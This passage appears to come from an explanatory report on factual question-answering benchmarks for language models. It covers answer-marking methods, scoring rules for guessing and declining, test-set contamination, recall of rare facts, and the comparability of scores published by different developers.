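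Some of these disagreements have an explanation. Sources disagree on whether Mother Teresa was born on August 26 or August 27, 1910, and models that gave both dates usually added that August 27 was the date of her baptism. In other cases, one account may be a mistake. One source reported 78 votes in favor at the first reading of New Zealand's same-sex marriage bill, and another reported 80, which Pan and colleagues describe as a corrected tally. A model that knows only the corrected number gets only partial credit. The test therefore measures how many published accounts a model remembers rather than whether it knows the truth.

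### Marking answers written as sentences

Exact match fails most often when a model answers in sentences. "Michael Jordan returned to the NBA in 1995" does not match "1995", although it contains the right year. This is the main reason InstructGPT scored only 12.6% without demonstrations. Testers have tried several remedies, but each can still mark answers incorrectly.

The simplest approach is to keep the output short, as Meta's stop rule for LLaMA does. For TriviaQA and HotpotQA, *From Confidence to Collapse in LLM Factual Robustness* describes a stricter limit of five tokens, along with two demonstrations. A model that begins with "The answer to this question is" would reach the limit before giving the answer, and a long name might not fit either.

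The same study then counted an output as correct if it contained the reference answer. This rule accepts the sentence about Michael Jordan, but it also accepts some wrong answers. For example, one SimpleQA question is which Dutch player scored an open-play goal against Argentina at the 2022 World Cup. The answer is Wout Weghorst, but the rule would also accept "Virgil van Dijk and Wout Weghorst". A model could even be marked correct for listing the whole team.

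Short reference answers make false matches more likely. A program that searches for letters instead of whole words will find "no" inside "know", so "I don't know" would be marked correct for many of HotpotQA's yes-or-no questions. Searching for the reference answer also rejects correct answers that use different words, such as "Kennedy Space Center" when the only reference answer is "florida".

Testers can instead add more accepted answers to the key, by taking them from a database of names or by writing patterns that allow some variation. Kamalloo and colleagues tried seven systems on CuratedTREC, an older set of 444 questions whose keys are such patterns. Scores from the patterns were 9.9 points too low on average, compared with about 24 points for exact match on Natural Questions. They also put the systems in almost exactly the same order as people did, except for the two InstructGPT runs.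 But a longer key can let wrong answers through, because a name such as "Washington" can refer to a president, a city or a state.

A trained equivalence model can recognize correct answers that are missing from the reference list, without anyone having to extend the list. BEM, a version of BERT, was trained on pairs of answers that people had labeled as equivalent or not. Given the question, the reference answer and the system's answer, it predicts whether the two answers mean the same thing. Kamalloo and colleagues found that BEM accepted more than half of the 493 correct answers that exact match had rejected.

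However, BEM was trained on SQuAD, where systems copy short answers from a passage, and it had trouble judging InstructGPT's long answers. Without demonstrations, InstructGPT gave 86 wrong answers, 47 of which included claims that the researchers could not trace to any source. BEM marked 18 of those 47 as correct. As a result, BEM scored InstructGPT higher without demonstrations than with 64, while people scored it lower.

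Most recent benchmarks use another language model as a judge. The judge's prompt contains the question, the reference answer, the model's answer and an instruction to decide whether the model's answer is correct. In the same experiment, InstructGPT as a judge corrected 70% of exact match's errors, but it accepted 30 of the 47 untraceable answers. GPT-4 corrected slightly more errors and accepted only nine untraceable answers. The judges did little better than exact match when the question was ambiguous or the reference answer was wrong.

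Kamalloo and colleagues measured how well each method's ranking of the 12 systems agreed with the human ranking, using Kendall's τ. It is 1 if two rankings are the same and about 0 if they are unrelated:

| Marking method | Agreement with the human ranking (τ) |
|---|---|
| Exact match | 0.23 |
| F1 | 0.37 |
| BEM | 0.70 |
| InstructGPT as judge | 0.75 |

One example of a false answer that automatic marking accepted is debatable. Asked who won the Oscar for best actor in 1975, InstructGPT named Jack Nicholson, who received the award in 1976. But the 1976 ceremony honored films from 1975, so a reasonable person could accept the answer.

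Newer judges agree with people more often. Pan and colleagues had three graduate students mark answers from four models on *ElephantBench*, and compared their marks with those of GPT-5.6-Sol:

| Model that answered | Same mark from judge and people | Complete, by people | Complete, by judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi-K3 | 92.8% | 44.5% | 45.8% |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 92.6% | 36.8% | 38.8% |
| Gemini-3.1-Pro | 90.1% | 40.4% | 41.9% |
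| Claude-Opus-4.8 | 93.4% | 35.2% | 36.1% |

The judge ranked the four models in the same order as the students did, but gave all of them slightly higher scores. The gap was largest for the judge's own answers, but the differences are far too small to show favoritism.

The choice of judge can slightly affect results. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) reports that when language models marked answers to difficult science questions against a reference answer, the accuracy figures were close to those from human marking. Three different judges produced slightly different rankings, so the paper recommends that everyone use the same one. In practice, benchmarks use different judges. Jackson and colleagues chose Gemini 2.5 Flash because it agreed with human marking better than three other models did, including GPT-5.

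A grader can be right about nearly all answers and still be wrong about many of the ones it rejects. Wei and colleagues read 300 of the marks that ChatGPT gave on SimpleQA and disagreed with only two. They also had a person answer 1,000 of the questions to check the answer key. ChatGPT rejected 56 of that person's answers, but 15 of those were correct. These 15 were only 1.5% of all the answers but more than a quarter of the rejections. Such errors matter more as models improve, because they can account for a large share of the marks lost by a model that gets nearly everything right.

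Haas, Yona and colleagues (2025) made *SimpleQA Verified*, a cleaned-up version of the test with 1,000 questions, and looked for answers that a judge marks inconsistently. They had the judge mark each answer ten times with a lot of randomness, then read the answers with the most mixed marks. Many were approximately correct numbers, refusals that included some information, or correct answers with extra details.

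The judge's instructions are now more specific, and the answer key gives a range for numbers. For example, one reference answer is 8,282 United Nations volunteers, and the judge accepts anything from 8,199 to 8,365. Adding the ranges raised Gemini 2.5 Pro's score from 56.5 to 58.4. The judge also ignores extra information unless it contradicts the reference, so a response with the correct name can earn full marks even if the rest is invented.

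If a response lists several possible answers without committing to one, the judge treats the question as unanswered. This prevents a model from getting credit by listing every candidate. In *ElephantBench*, the rule is nearly the opposite, because a model needs to give several answers to get full marks.

### Guessing and declining to answer

Exact match never penalizes a guess. SimpleQA separates wrong answers from declined ones by marking each response as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If a model attempts *t* of *n* questions and gets *c* right, then

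overall correct = *c* ÷ *n*

correct given attempted = *c* ÷ *t*

The main score is the harmonic mean of the two, which simplifies to

F-score = 2*c* ÷ (*n* + *t*)

A wrong answer increases *t*, which lowers the score only slightly. Suppose a model attempts 60 of 100 questions and gets 30 right, for an F-score of 60 ÷ 160 = 37.5%. If it then guesses on the other 40 and gets a quarter of them right, its F-score rises to 80 ÷ 200 = 40%, even though it has given 30 more wrong answers.

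A guess raises a model's expected F-score if its chance of being right is more than half the current F-score. A model with an F-score of 40% therefore gains on average by guessing whenever it is more than 20% sure. Wei and colleagues also warn that the F-score rewards guessing, but they put the threshold much higher, at 50%.

They suggest an alternative without this loophole. A correct answer earns 1 point, a declined question earns 0, and a wrong answer loses *p* points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is greater than *p* ÷ (1 + *p*). The model should therefore answer only when it is more than 50% sure if *p* = 1, or more than 90% sure if *p* = 9. Exact match is the same rule with *p* = 0, so any guess that might be right raises the expected score.

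To use such a rule well, a model needs a good estimate of how likely it is to be right. When Wei and colleagues asked models to state their confidence, their stated confidence was consistently too high. Asking each question 100 times and counting how often a model gave the same answer worked better as an estimate. More frequent answers were more likely to be correct, and for OpenAI's o1-preview, the frequency of an answer was about equal to its accuracy.

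Haas and colleagues give results for 13 models on SimpleQA Verified from September 2025. The last column, which subtracts wrong answers from correct ones, follows from their figures:

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Not attempted | F-score | Correct minus wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 55.3 | 43.6 | 1.1 | 55.6 | 11.7 |
| GPT-5 | 50.9 | 43.7 | 5.4 | 52.3 | 7.2 |
| o3 | 51.6 | 47.7 | 0.7 | 51.9 | 3.9 |
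| GPT-4.1 | 39.8 | 59.5 | 0.7 | 39.9 | −19.7 |
| Claude Opus 4 | 19.2 | 16.3 | 64.5 | 28.3 | 2.9 |

Claude Opus 4 answered only about a third of the questions. It ranked seventh by F-score, far behind GPT-4.1, but fourth when a wrong answer subtracts as many points as a correct one adds. Models with search tools got nearly everything right, so the questions are difficult only when models must answer from memory.

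The cleaning that produced SimpleQA Verified also gives some idea of how many errors SimpleQA contained. Wei and colleagues had estimated that about 3% of SimpleQA's questions were ambiguous or had a faulty answer key. Haas and colleagues first removed near-duplicates, such as most of the 119 questions about when Colombian towns were founded. They then checked the sources for 1,218 remaining questions and rejected 145 (12%) for ambiguity or conflicting answers.

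The two figures may both be right. In the earlier steps, Haas and colleagues preferred questions that GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude 3.7 Sonnet all got wrong. A question with a wrong answer key looks difficult for every model, so this selection would have kept it. The same preference probably explains why GPT-4o scored 3.5 points lower on SimpleQA Verified than on SimpleQA.

AA-Omniscience, from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, makes the penalty for wrong answers part of its main score. Its questions cover subjects such as law, health and software engineering, and the prompt tells models that declining is better than a wrong answer. Jackson and colleagues define three measures, where *c* is the number of correct answers, *i* the number of incorrect ones and *n* the number of questions:

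net score = 100 × (*c* − *i*) ÷ *n*

accuracy = *c* ÷ *n*

hallucination rate = *i* ÷ (*n* − *c*)

The hallucination rate is the number of wrong answers divided by the number of questions the model did not answer correctly. The second number also includes questions that the model declined or answered too imprecisely, for example by giving "25" when the reference was 24.8. These imprecise answers count as partly correct and neither raise nor lower the net score.

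When the test came out in November 2025, only three of 36 models scored above zero, so a model that declined every question would have scored zero and come fourth. Claude 4.1 Opus led with a net score of 4.8 and an accuracy of 36%. GPT-5 had a higher accuracy, 39%, but its net score was about −10 because it gave wrong answers to 81% of the questions it didn't get right, instead of declining them.

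Models have improved a great deal since then. At the start of November 2026, Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* page listed Gemini 4 Carbon first with a net score of 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Claude Fable 5.1 had the highest accuracy, at 68%.

The formulas show how Gemini 4 Carbon could come first without the highest accuracy. Its hallucination rate of 11% and its net score together imply that it answered about 59% of the questions correctly and 5% wrongly. Claude Fable 5.1 must have answered about 22% wrongly, since 68 − 22 = 46, which is more than two thirds of those it did not get right. On a test that counts only correct answers, Claude Fable 5.1 would have beaten Gemini 4 Carbon by about nine points.

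These results can't be compared with those from 2025, because version 1.1 leaves out questions that had become too easy. It has 3,000 questions, according to Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*, while the first version had 6,000. Most models score lower on the new version, so they have probably improved more since 2025 than the net scores suggest.

A low hallucination rate does not require much knowledge. On the first version of the test, Artificial Analysis listed MiniCPM5-1B, a very small model, with the lowest rate, 1%. It must have declined nearly every question that it did not get at least partly right. A model that declined every question would have a rate of 0%, so the hallucination rate is useful only alongside accuracy.

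## Test questions already seen in training

A model can answer a test question correctly only because its training data included the question. If a tester fine-tunes the model on the benchmark's own training questions, those may include a near-copy of the test question. The test question and its answer may also be in the pretraining text, the collection of mostly web pages that a model learns from before any fine-tuning.

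### Near-copies among the training questions

*Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets* (Lewis, Stenetorp and Riedel, 2020) measured how often test questions repeat training questions in open Natural Questions and unfiltered TriviaQA. Neither dataset contains exact duplicates, but a random split can still put one wording of a question in the training set and another in the test set.

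"Question and Answer Test-Train Overlap in Open-Domain Question Answering Datasets" found repeated answers automatically, by normalizing all the answers and searching for matches. Reworded questions are harder to find automatically, so the study took 1,000 random test questions from each dataset and listed up to 50 training questions with similar answers for each. Three experts then searched these lists for reworded versions of the test question.

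| Dataset | Answer also in the training set | Question also in the training set, reworded |
|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 63.6% | 32.5% |
| TriviaQA | 71.7% | 33.6% |

TriviaQA's share of repeated answers is higher partly because each question has about 14 accepted answers on average, compared with 1.2 in Natural Questions.

Most of the repeated questions are nearly identical. For example, the test question "who plays max voice in a goofy movie" matches the training question "who does max voice in a goofy movie". In a sample of 100 such pairs, 81 differed by only one or two words. A repeated test question in Natural Questions has 2.8 near-copies on average, presumably because many people search for the same thing in slightly different words.

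Lewis and colleagues then compared exact-match scores on test questions with and without this overlap. The results for Natural Questions were:

| System | All questions | Near-copy in training | Only the answer in training | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FiD, open-book | 51.4 | 71.3 | 48.3 | 34.5 |
| DPR, open-book | 41.3 | 69.4 | 34.6 | 19.3 |
| T5-11B with extra training, closed-book | 36.6 | 77.2 | 22.2 | 9.4 |
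| BART, closed-book | 26.5 | 67.6 | 10.2 | 0.8 |
| Copying the answer to the most similar training question | 26.7 | 69.4 | 7.0 | 0.0 |

(T5's total is higher than the 34.8 reported earlier, probably because it comes from the first version of the paper by Roberts and colleagues.)

Repeated questions contributed about 25 of T5's 36.6 points (0.325 × 77.2 ≈ 25). On the other two thirds of the test, which had no near-copy in training, the table implies that T5 answered about 15% correctly and FiD about 41%. This 26-point gap is wider than the 15-point gap on the full test.

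BART, a smaller model from Facebook, almost never answered correctly unless the answer was among the answers to its training questions. It scored about the same overall as a system that only copies answers. BART did similarly on TriviaQA, scoring 67.3 on repeated questions and 0.8 on questions with no overlap.

The questions without overlap are probably harder, so memorization does not explain the whole drop. Common answers, such as famous people, countries and small numbers, are more likely to appear in the training set too. Even FiD, which can look facts up, scored half as high on questions with no overlap as on repeated ones. But T5's score fell by almost 90%, so memorized training questions probably account for much of the difference. Giving the same groups of questions to a model that has not been fine-tuned would help separate the two causes.

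### What BART recalled from passages

Wang and colleagues tested BART on SQuAD, where they found near-copies of only about 1% of test questions in the training set. After fine-tuning on question-and-answer pairs, BART scored 1.5% on SQuAD, compared with 23.0% on Natural Questions and 24.9% on TriviaQA. We would expect this gap if BART relied on repeated questions, though some SQuAD questions may also be unclear without their paragraphs.

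They then trained BART on the SQuAD passages before fine-tuning it on questions about them. To check what it had memorized, they blanked out the answers in the passages and had the model fill them in. A filled-in answer counted only if the model also reproduced the words that followed it.

| Passages in training | Blanks filled correctly | Test questions answered correctly, judged by people |
|---|---|---|
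| 20 | 87.3% | 30.0% of 10 |
| 160 | 72.6% | 6.5% of 93 |
| 547 | 66.3% | 6.9% of 306 |

BART filled in only 3.9% of the blanks with 6,020 passages. It could therefore memorize a small set of passages, but it seldom used them to answer questions. When Wang and colleagues trained it to write out the passage before the answer, its accuracy rose from 6.5% to 20.4% with 160 passages, and from 6.9% to 11.8% with 547.

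Fine-tuning on questions also made the model worse at recalling the passages. With 160 passages, the share of blanks it filled correctly fell from 72.6% to 10.9%. When special markers distinguished passages from questions during training, the share after fine-tuning was 51.4%, so much of the drop may have come from confusion about which task to perform rather than from forgetting.

The experiment shows that a model can answer a question incorrectly even when its training text contained the answer. BART is small and old, though, and larger models are much better at using what they memorize.

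### Why few-shot tests avoid most of the overlap

In a few-shot test, the model gets only the few training questions in the prompt, so it cannot memorize thousands of them as T5 and BART did.

By the earlier estimate, 64 random demonstrations per question would reveal at most about three answers across the whole Natural Questions test. The overlap figures give a similar result of between two and three, since about 1,170 test questions have an average of 2.8 near-copies each in the training set.

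Choosing demonstrations by similarity can put near-copies of test questions in the prompt, which restores the advantage of having seen them in training. Lewis and colleagues scored 22.2% on Natural Questions by copying the answer to the training question with the most similar keywords. The 7-billion-parameter LLaMA scored 22.0% with five random demonstrations.

Few-shot testing also offers no protection if the benchmark's training questions were already in the pretraining text.

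### GPT-3's contamination check

Brown and colleagues tried to remove benchmark questions from GPT-3's pretraining text by deleting passages that shared 13 consecutive words with a benchmark. A bug left some overlap in place. Retraining would have been too expensive, so they instead measured how the remaining overlap affected the scores.

They flagged a TriviaQA question if ten consecutive words also appeared in the pretraining text. For Natural Questions, the threshold was 11 words.

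| Benchmark | Questions flagged | Score on flagged questions | Score on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA, Wikipedia development set | 1,390 of 7,993 | 70.8 | 71.3 |
| Natural Questions | 52 of 3,610 | 32.7 | 29.8 |

The TriviaQA result is fairly strong evidence against a large effect from copied text. The standard error of the difference is about 1.3 points, so an advantage of more than about two points on the flagged questions is unlikely. These questions are 17% of the test, so a two-point advantage on them would add less than half a point to the total score. On Natural Questions, the three-point difference could easily be chance, because it depends on only 52 questions.

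Wang and colleagues had suggested that GPT-3 might have seen most of TriviaQA's test questions and answers. If it had seen them word for word, the check would have flagged far more than 17% of the questions, but the check could not rule out reworded copies. A third of TriviaQA's test questions have a near-copy in the benchmark's own training set, so many more near-copies probably exist on the web.

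The test question "What is measured by a Hygrometer?" and the training question "what does a hygrometer measure?" have the same answer but share no more than two consecutive words. A search for ten-word matches would miss this pair.

### Newer ways to find leaked questions

If a developer has published a model's training text, researchers can search it for test questions. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) describes a tool for finding exact phrases in web-scale collections. The paper distinguishes pages that contain both the question and the answer as they appear in the benchmark, pages that give the answer in ordinary prose, and pages that contain only the question. Most of the contaminated items it found had exact copies of both the question and the answer. Very short questions also matched unrelated pages.

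Developers can filter test questions out of the text before training. For *K2-Horizon* (2026), a family of open models, the developers searched their data for eight-word sequences from 208 benchmarks and removed documents that matched the 18 benchmarks whose results they report. At most 0.026% of documents matched in any part of the data. They acknowledge that the method misses paraphrases and translations.

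For two benchmarks, the K2-Horizon developers counted only matches with the test questions. A developer who did the same for Natural Questions could leave its training questions in the pretraining text, and those include near-copies of about a third of the test questions.

*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization* (2026) measured how badly such filters handle rewording. It collected passages from real training text that were confirmed to have the same meaning as test items, including items from programming benchmarks. GPT-3's 13-word method removed at most about 6% of these passages.

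If the training text is secret, a tester has to look for signs in the model itself that it has seen the test questions. One method checks whether the model assigns unusually high probability to the words of a question. According to *Obscuring Data Contamination Through Translation* (2026), earlier evaluations found that this signal can be weak in modern models and that small changes in wording can alter the result.

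Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*, tested four current base models more directly. They gave each model five demonstrations and a test question, then made it keep generating after it answered. A base model continues with more questions in the same format. If it reproduces another question from the test set with the correct answer, and neither was in the prompt, it was very probably trained on them.

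One model, ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, reproduced 85.4% of OpenBookQA, a science test, and 96.3% of HumanEval, a programming test. On TriviaQA, no model reproduced more than 0.3% of the questions. Scores barely changed when the reproduced questions counted as wrong:

| Base model | TriviaQA, 5-shot | With reproduced questions marked wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 88.92 | 88.90 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 85.97 | 85.72 |
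| Hy3-preview | 85.59 | 85.51 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 84.30 | 84.00 |

This result is good evidence that none of the four models memorized the TriviaQA file with its test questions in order, but weaker evidence that they had not memorized individual questions. On a quiz website, the question that follows is usually not the one that follows it in TriviaQA, so a model could have memorized the page without this test detecting it. Qin and colleagues caution that finding no matches does not prove the training data was clean. Their 20 benchmarks did not include Natural Questions or HotpotQA.

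### When training on the source is fair

A closed-book test measures what a model learned from its training text, so training on Wikipedia is legitimate. If a model can explain what "zip" stands for because it trained on the article about postal codes, the test is working as intended. Brown and colleagues made a similar distinction for reading comprehension tests such as SQuAD. In every overlap they inspected, GPT-3's training text included the source passage but not the questions and answers, so the model had gained only background information.

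Memorizing a benchmark's test questions and answers differs from learning from Wikipedia articles because it raises a model's score without helping it answer any other question. The 3,610 test questions in Natural Questions, for example, are only a sample of what people might look up, and a model that learned from Wikipedia articles can also answer many questions outside that sample.

Quiz websites are a harder case because a language model can learn real facts from old quizzes, as a person can. TriviaQA's questions came from such sites, so a model trained on those sites might have learned both the facts and the exact test questions. Rewording a question can show whether the model has learned more than a fixed question and answer, but not whether the benchmark is still a fair sample of what the model knows.

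*Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) made this kind of comparison for 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. In 104 statistical tests covering 13 models, it found no significant difference between questions worded like the article and natural rewordings. Reversing the question mattered more. If an article mentions that the band Oasis played its first show at the Boardwalk club, a direct question asks where Oasis first played, and a reverse question asks which band first played there. GPT-5 could recall 82.9% of the facts it had stored when asked directly and 74% when asked in reverse.

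Even legitimate training data can make a score less representative of a model's overall knowledge. Training repeatedly on Wikipedia would probably raise a model's scores on Natural Questions and HotpotQA, whose answers come from Wikipedia, more than it would improve the model's knowledge of facts found elsewhere.

### Accuracy and the number of documents

Models are much better at recalling facts that appear often in their training text. In *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge*, Kandpal, Deng and colleagues (2022) counted the documents related to questions in TriviaQA and Natural Questions. For "In what city was the poet Dante born?", they counted documents that mention both Dante and Florence. Of 300 such documents they checked for TriviaQA questions, 33% contained enough information to answer the question and another 27% contained some relevant information.

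The largest BLOOM model, with 176 billion parameters, answered about 25% of TriviaQA questions correctly when a question had around 10 related documents in the training data, and more than 55% when it had around 10,000. Many TriviaQA questions are about facts with 100 to 100,000 related documents.

Kandpal and colleagues found evidence that questions about rare facts are not inherently harder. On Natural Questions, human annotators who had the Wikipedia page did best on the questions with the fewest related documents, and models given the right paragraph showed roughly the same pattern.

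They also trained a 4.8-billion-parameter model twice to test whether related documents cause higher accuracy. For the second run, they deleted all documents related to 100 TriviaQA questions from each frequency range, about 30% of the training text. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many related documents but changed little on those that had few, because the first model had already done badly on them.

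In *When Not to Trust Language Models*, Mallen, Asai and colleagues (2022) found that popular subjects often dominate datasets such as Natural Questions. They therefore built PopQA, a dataset of about 14,000 questions generated from Wikidata, and measured each subject's popularity by its monthly Wikipedia page views.

A later version of GPT-3 answered 35% of PopQA correctly, and the 20-billion-parameter GPT-Neo answered 25%. On the 4,000 questions about the least popular subjects, they scored 19% and 16%, and a 6-billion-parameter model scored 15%. Larger models did better mostly on questions about popular subjects. Some of the correct answers about rare subjects were probably guesses, since a model can often guess a person's country from the name or answer "red" when asked for a color.

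The two studies disagree about how much larger models help with rare facts. Mallen and colleagues found little improvement, while Kandpal and colleagues found a steady but slow one. They measured rarity differently, and even a fact with few related documents in Natural Questions was something several people had searched for. Kandpal and colleagues extended the trend for BLOOM on questions with fewer than 100 related documents and estimated that a model would need more than 10¹⁸ parameters to match people or a strong retrieval system, though their introduction gives 10¹⁵ as an example. The estimate assumes that only the model's size changes, but later developers have also improved the training text and methods.

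*AFCS* (2026) replaced 5% of the text in a late training stage of OLMo 3, a 7-billion-parameter open model, with synthetic passages built around individual facts. The model scored 26.1 on PopQA and 32.1 on HotpotQA, compared with 23.2 and 28.1 after the same stage without these passages. In a separate comparison with another rewriting method, the gains were about 6 points for the rarest subjects and close to zero for the most popular.

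### Rare facts in current models

Frontier models store many more rare facts than older models do, but still have trouble recalling them. Calderon and colleagues tested storage by giving a model the Wikipedia text that leads up to a fact and checking whether the model could complete it. To test recall, they asked two direct and two reverse questions without that text, and the model had to answer all four reliably.

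The results for Gemini 3 Pro on facts from the least and most visited fifths of their Wikipedia pages were:

| | Rare facts | Popular facts |
|---|---|---|
| Stored | 94.5% | 99.5% |
| Recalled without written reasoning, if stored | 63.3% | 84.6% |
| Recalled with written reasoning, if stored | 83.4% | 95.9% |

The gap between rare and popular facts was 5 points for storage but 21 points for recall. Having models write out their reasoning reduced the recall gap to 12.5 points, although each question needed only one fact. The storage figures may be slightly too high, because the roughly 100 words of preceding text could help a model guess. Even the less visited Wikipedia pages may describe better-known things than much of the web does.

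Small models still seem to lack many rare facts altogether. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of facts not stored fell from 85% in the 1-billion-parameter model to 23% in the 27-billion-parameter model. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) examined questions that small models answered wrongly with high confidence, and measured how highly they ranked the first token of the correct answer. The token's median rank was 5 or 6 on TriviaQA, but on PopQA it was 16 for a Qwen model and 42 for a Mistral model.

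Longer answers show a similar difference between rare and popular subjects. *The Chronicles of RiDiC* (2026) had GPT-5 write about rivers, natural disasters and car models. GPT-5's factual accuracy ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 for popular subjects and from 0.50 to 0.63 for rare ones. In *Beyond Questions* (2026), GPT-5.4 produced 39% of the reference facts about the most documented subjects and 24% of those about the least documented. The share of its statements that were correct fell only from 79% to 76%, so it mainly left out more facts about rare subjects.

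If the test questions have not leaked, a high score on TriviaQA or Natural Questions is good evidence that a model can recall common facts. It is weak evidence about rare facts, because they make up too little of the test. Suppose 90% of a benchmark's questions are about common facts. A model that gets 90% of these and 20% of the rare ones right scores 83%. Another that gets 88% and 50% right scores about 84%, although it knows two and a half times as many of the rare facts. Separate scores for common and rare facts, like those for PopQA, would make the difference obvious.

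## Comparing published scores across model reports

Few people can rerun a benchmark on every model they want to compare, so most comparisons rely on scores that different developers published. Of the six model reports from 2025 and 2026 discussed below, none lists a HotpotQA score, and only three list a score for Natural Questions or TriviaQA. None of those three gives the version of the question set beside the score.

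### Which benchmarks developers still report

Google's *Gemma 3 Technical Report* (2025) includes scores for both Natural Questions and TriviaQA. Of the two, *Olmo 3* (2025), from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), includes only Natural Questions, and *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, includes only TriviaQA. Neither benchmark appears in the base-model comparisons in *K2-V2* (2025), which describes an open model with 70 billion parameters, or in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026). Google's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026), which covers only instruction-trained models, also omits both.

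| Model | Type | Natural Questions | TriviaQA | Demonstrations | Metric | Question set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 27B | Base | 36.1 | 85.5 | 5 | "Accuracy" | Not given |
| Olmo 3 7B | Base | 32.6 | – | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| Olmo 3 32B | Base | 49.0 | – | Not given | Not given | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V3.2 | Base | – | 83.3 | 5 | Exact match | Not given |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Base | – | 82.8 | 5 | Exact match | Not given |
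| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | Base | – | 85.6 | 5 | Exact match | Not given |
| K2-V2 | Base | – | – | | | |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | Base | – | – | | | |
| Gemma 4 31B | Instruction-trained | – | – | | | |

"Not given" means that the detail is missing from the developer's tables of results and settings.

Google's settings table for Gemma 3 also labels both tests "sampling" rather than "scoring". In a sampling test the model writes an answer, while in a scoring test the tester compares the probabilities the model gives to each option in a fixed list. The label does not show how answers were judged correct, which could be by exact match or by a looser rule that accepts any response containing the reference answer.

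DeepSeek probably dropped TriviaQA because it no longer separates strong models well. DeepSeek-V4-Pro has almost six times as many parameters as DeepSeek-V4-Flash but scored only 2.8 points higher on TriviaQA. The gap was 25.1 points on SimpleQA Verified and 28.7 on the closed-book part of the FACTS benchmark. However, DeepSeek dropped FACTS, MMLU and several others at the same time, so it may instead have wanted a shorter list.

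DeepSeek's list still includes SimpleQA Verified, but DeepSeek unusually runs it with 25 demonstrations and scores it by exact match, whereas Haas and colleagues designed it for a language-model judge. DeepSeek-V4-Pro's score of 55.2 is therefore not directly comparable to the 55.3% that Gemini 2.5 Pro got right in Haas and colleagues' test, although the numbers are nearly the same.

For Gemma 4, Google reports scores on harder tests of reasoning and expert knowledge, such as MMLU Pro, GPQA Diamond and Humanity's Last Exam. On most of these tests, the models write out their reasoning before answering. Google says that training on examples of hedging and refusal improved "factuality metrics", but gives no scores for them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the two Gemma reports whether Gemma 4 31B stores more everyday facts than Gemma 3 27B.

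Scores for the strongest closed models on the older benchmarks can come from outside researchers. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tests OpenAI's GPT-5.2 and three open models on TriviaQA and Natural Questions. It uses exact match and a looser measure, in which GPT-5-mini extracts a single answer from the response and a program checks whether that answer contains a reference answer. Extracting a single answer stops a model from getting credit by listing many guesses. OpenAI and Google have their own newer tests, SimpleQA and SimpleQA Verified, but those scores are not comparable with exact-match scores on TriviaQA.

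### One model in two laboratories

Google and Ai2 both tested Gemma 2 9B, an older Google base model, which shows how much the setup alone can change a score:

| Benchmark | Google's score | Ai2's score | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 40.2 | 40.0 | −0.2 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a sentence ending) | 81.9 | 81.8 | −0.1 |
| BIG-Bench Hard (mixed reasoning) | 69.4 | 68.8 | −0.6 |
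| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 70.2 | 68.5 | −1.7 |
| DROP (reading with arithmetic) | 71.5 | 68.2 | −3.3 |
| Natural Questions | 29.2 | 40.4 | +11.2 |
| WinoGrande (working out what a pronoun refers to) | 73.9 | 88.8 | +14.9 |

Google's and Ai2's scores mostly agree to within a few points, but on Natural Questions Ai2's is 11.2 points higher. The most likely explanation is that Google used exact match and Ai2 used F1. Sun and colleagues reported both measures for four models on Natural Questions with five demonstrations. F1 was higher by 8.0 points for OPT, 10.0 for UL2, 10.7 for PaLM and 13.3 for Codex, so a gap of 11.2 is about what we would expect from the difference in measures. On DROP, where Google does use F1, Ai2's score is slightly lower than Google's, so Ai2's tests are not generally more lenient.

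This difference is large enough to reverse a ranking. When Ai2 tested both Olmo 3 7B and Gemma 2 9B, Gemma was 7.8 points ahead. Comparing Ai2's score of 32.6 for Olmo with Google's score of 29.2 for Gemma would instead put Olmo 3.4 points ahead.

Results from two laboratories can also be compared through a model that both tested. Olmo 3 32B's reported score is 49.0 and Gemma 3 27B's is 36.1, but Gemma 2 9B scored 11.2 points higher in Ai2's setup. The same increase would give Gemma 3 27B about 47. The gap between F1 and exact match varied from 8 to 13 points in tests by Sun and colleagues, and an increase in that range would put Gemma 3 27B between 44 and 49. Olmo is therefore probably level or slightly ahead, rather than 13 points ahead.

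Sometimes a single table mixes results from two setups. *K2-V2* lists a WinoGrande score of 90.3 for Olmo 3 32B, while the other outside models in the table score between 79.8 and 85.3. The K2-V2 developers seem to have copied Olmo's scores from Ai2's report, which has the same figures, to the decimal, for WinoGrande, HellaSwag, BIG-Bench Hard and a fourth test. Gemma 2 9B scored 15 points higher on WinoGrande in Ai2's setup than in Google's, so Olmo's lead in this table may come entirely from the setup.

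TriviaQA scores can differ even when the shot counts match. DeepSeek reports a five-shot score of 82.8 for DeepSeek-V4-Flash. Qin and colleagues, who tested the same base model while searching for leaked questions, measured 85.97, also with five shots. This 3.2-point difference is larger than the gap between Flash and Pro in DeepSeek's own results, so a reader who took Flash's score from Qin and colleagues and Pro's score (85.6) from DeepSeek would rank Flash above Pro.

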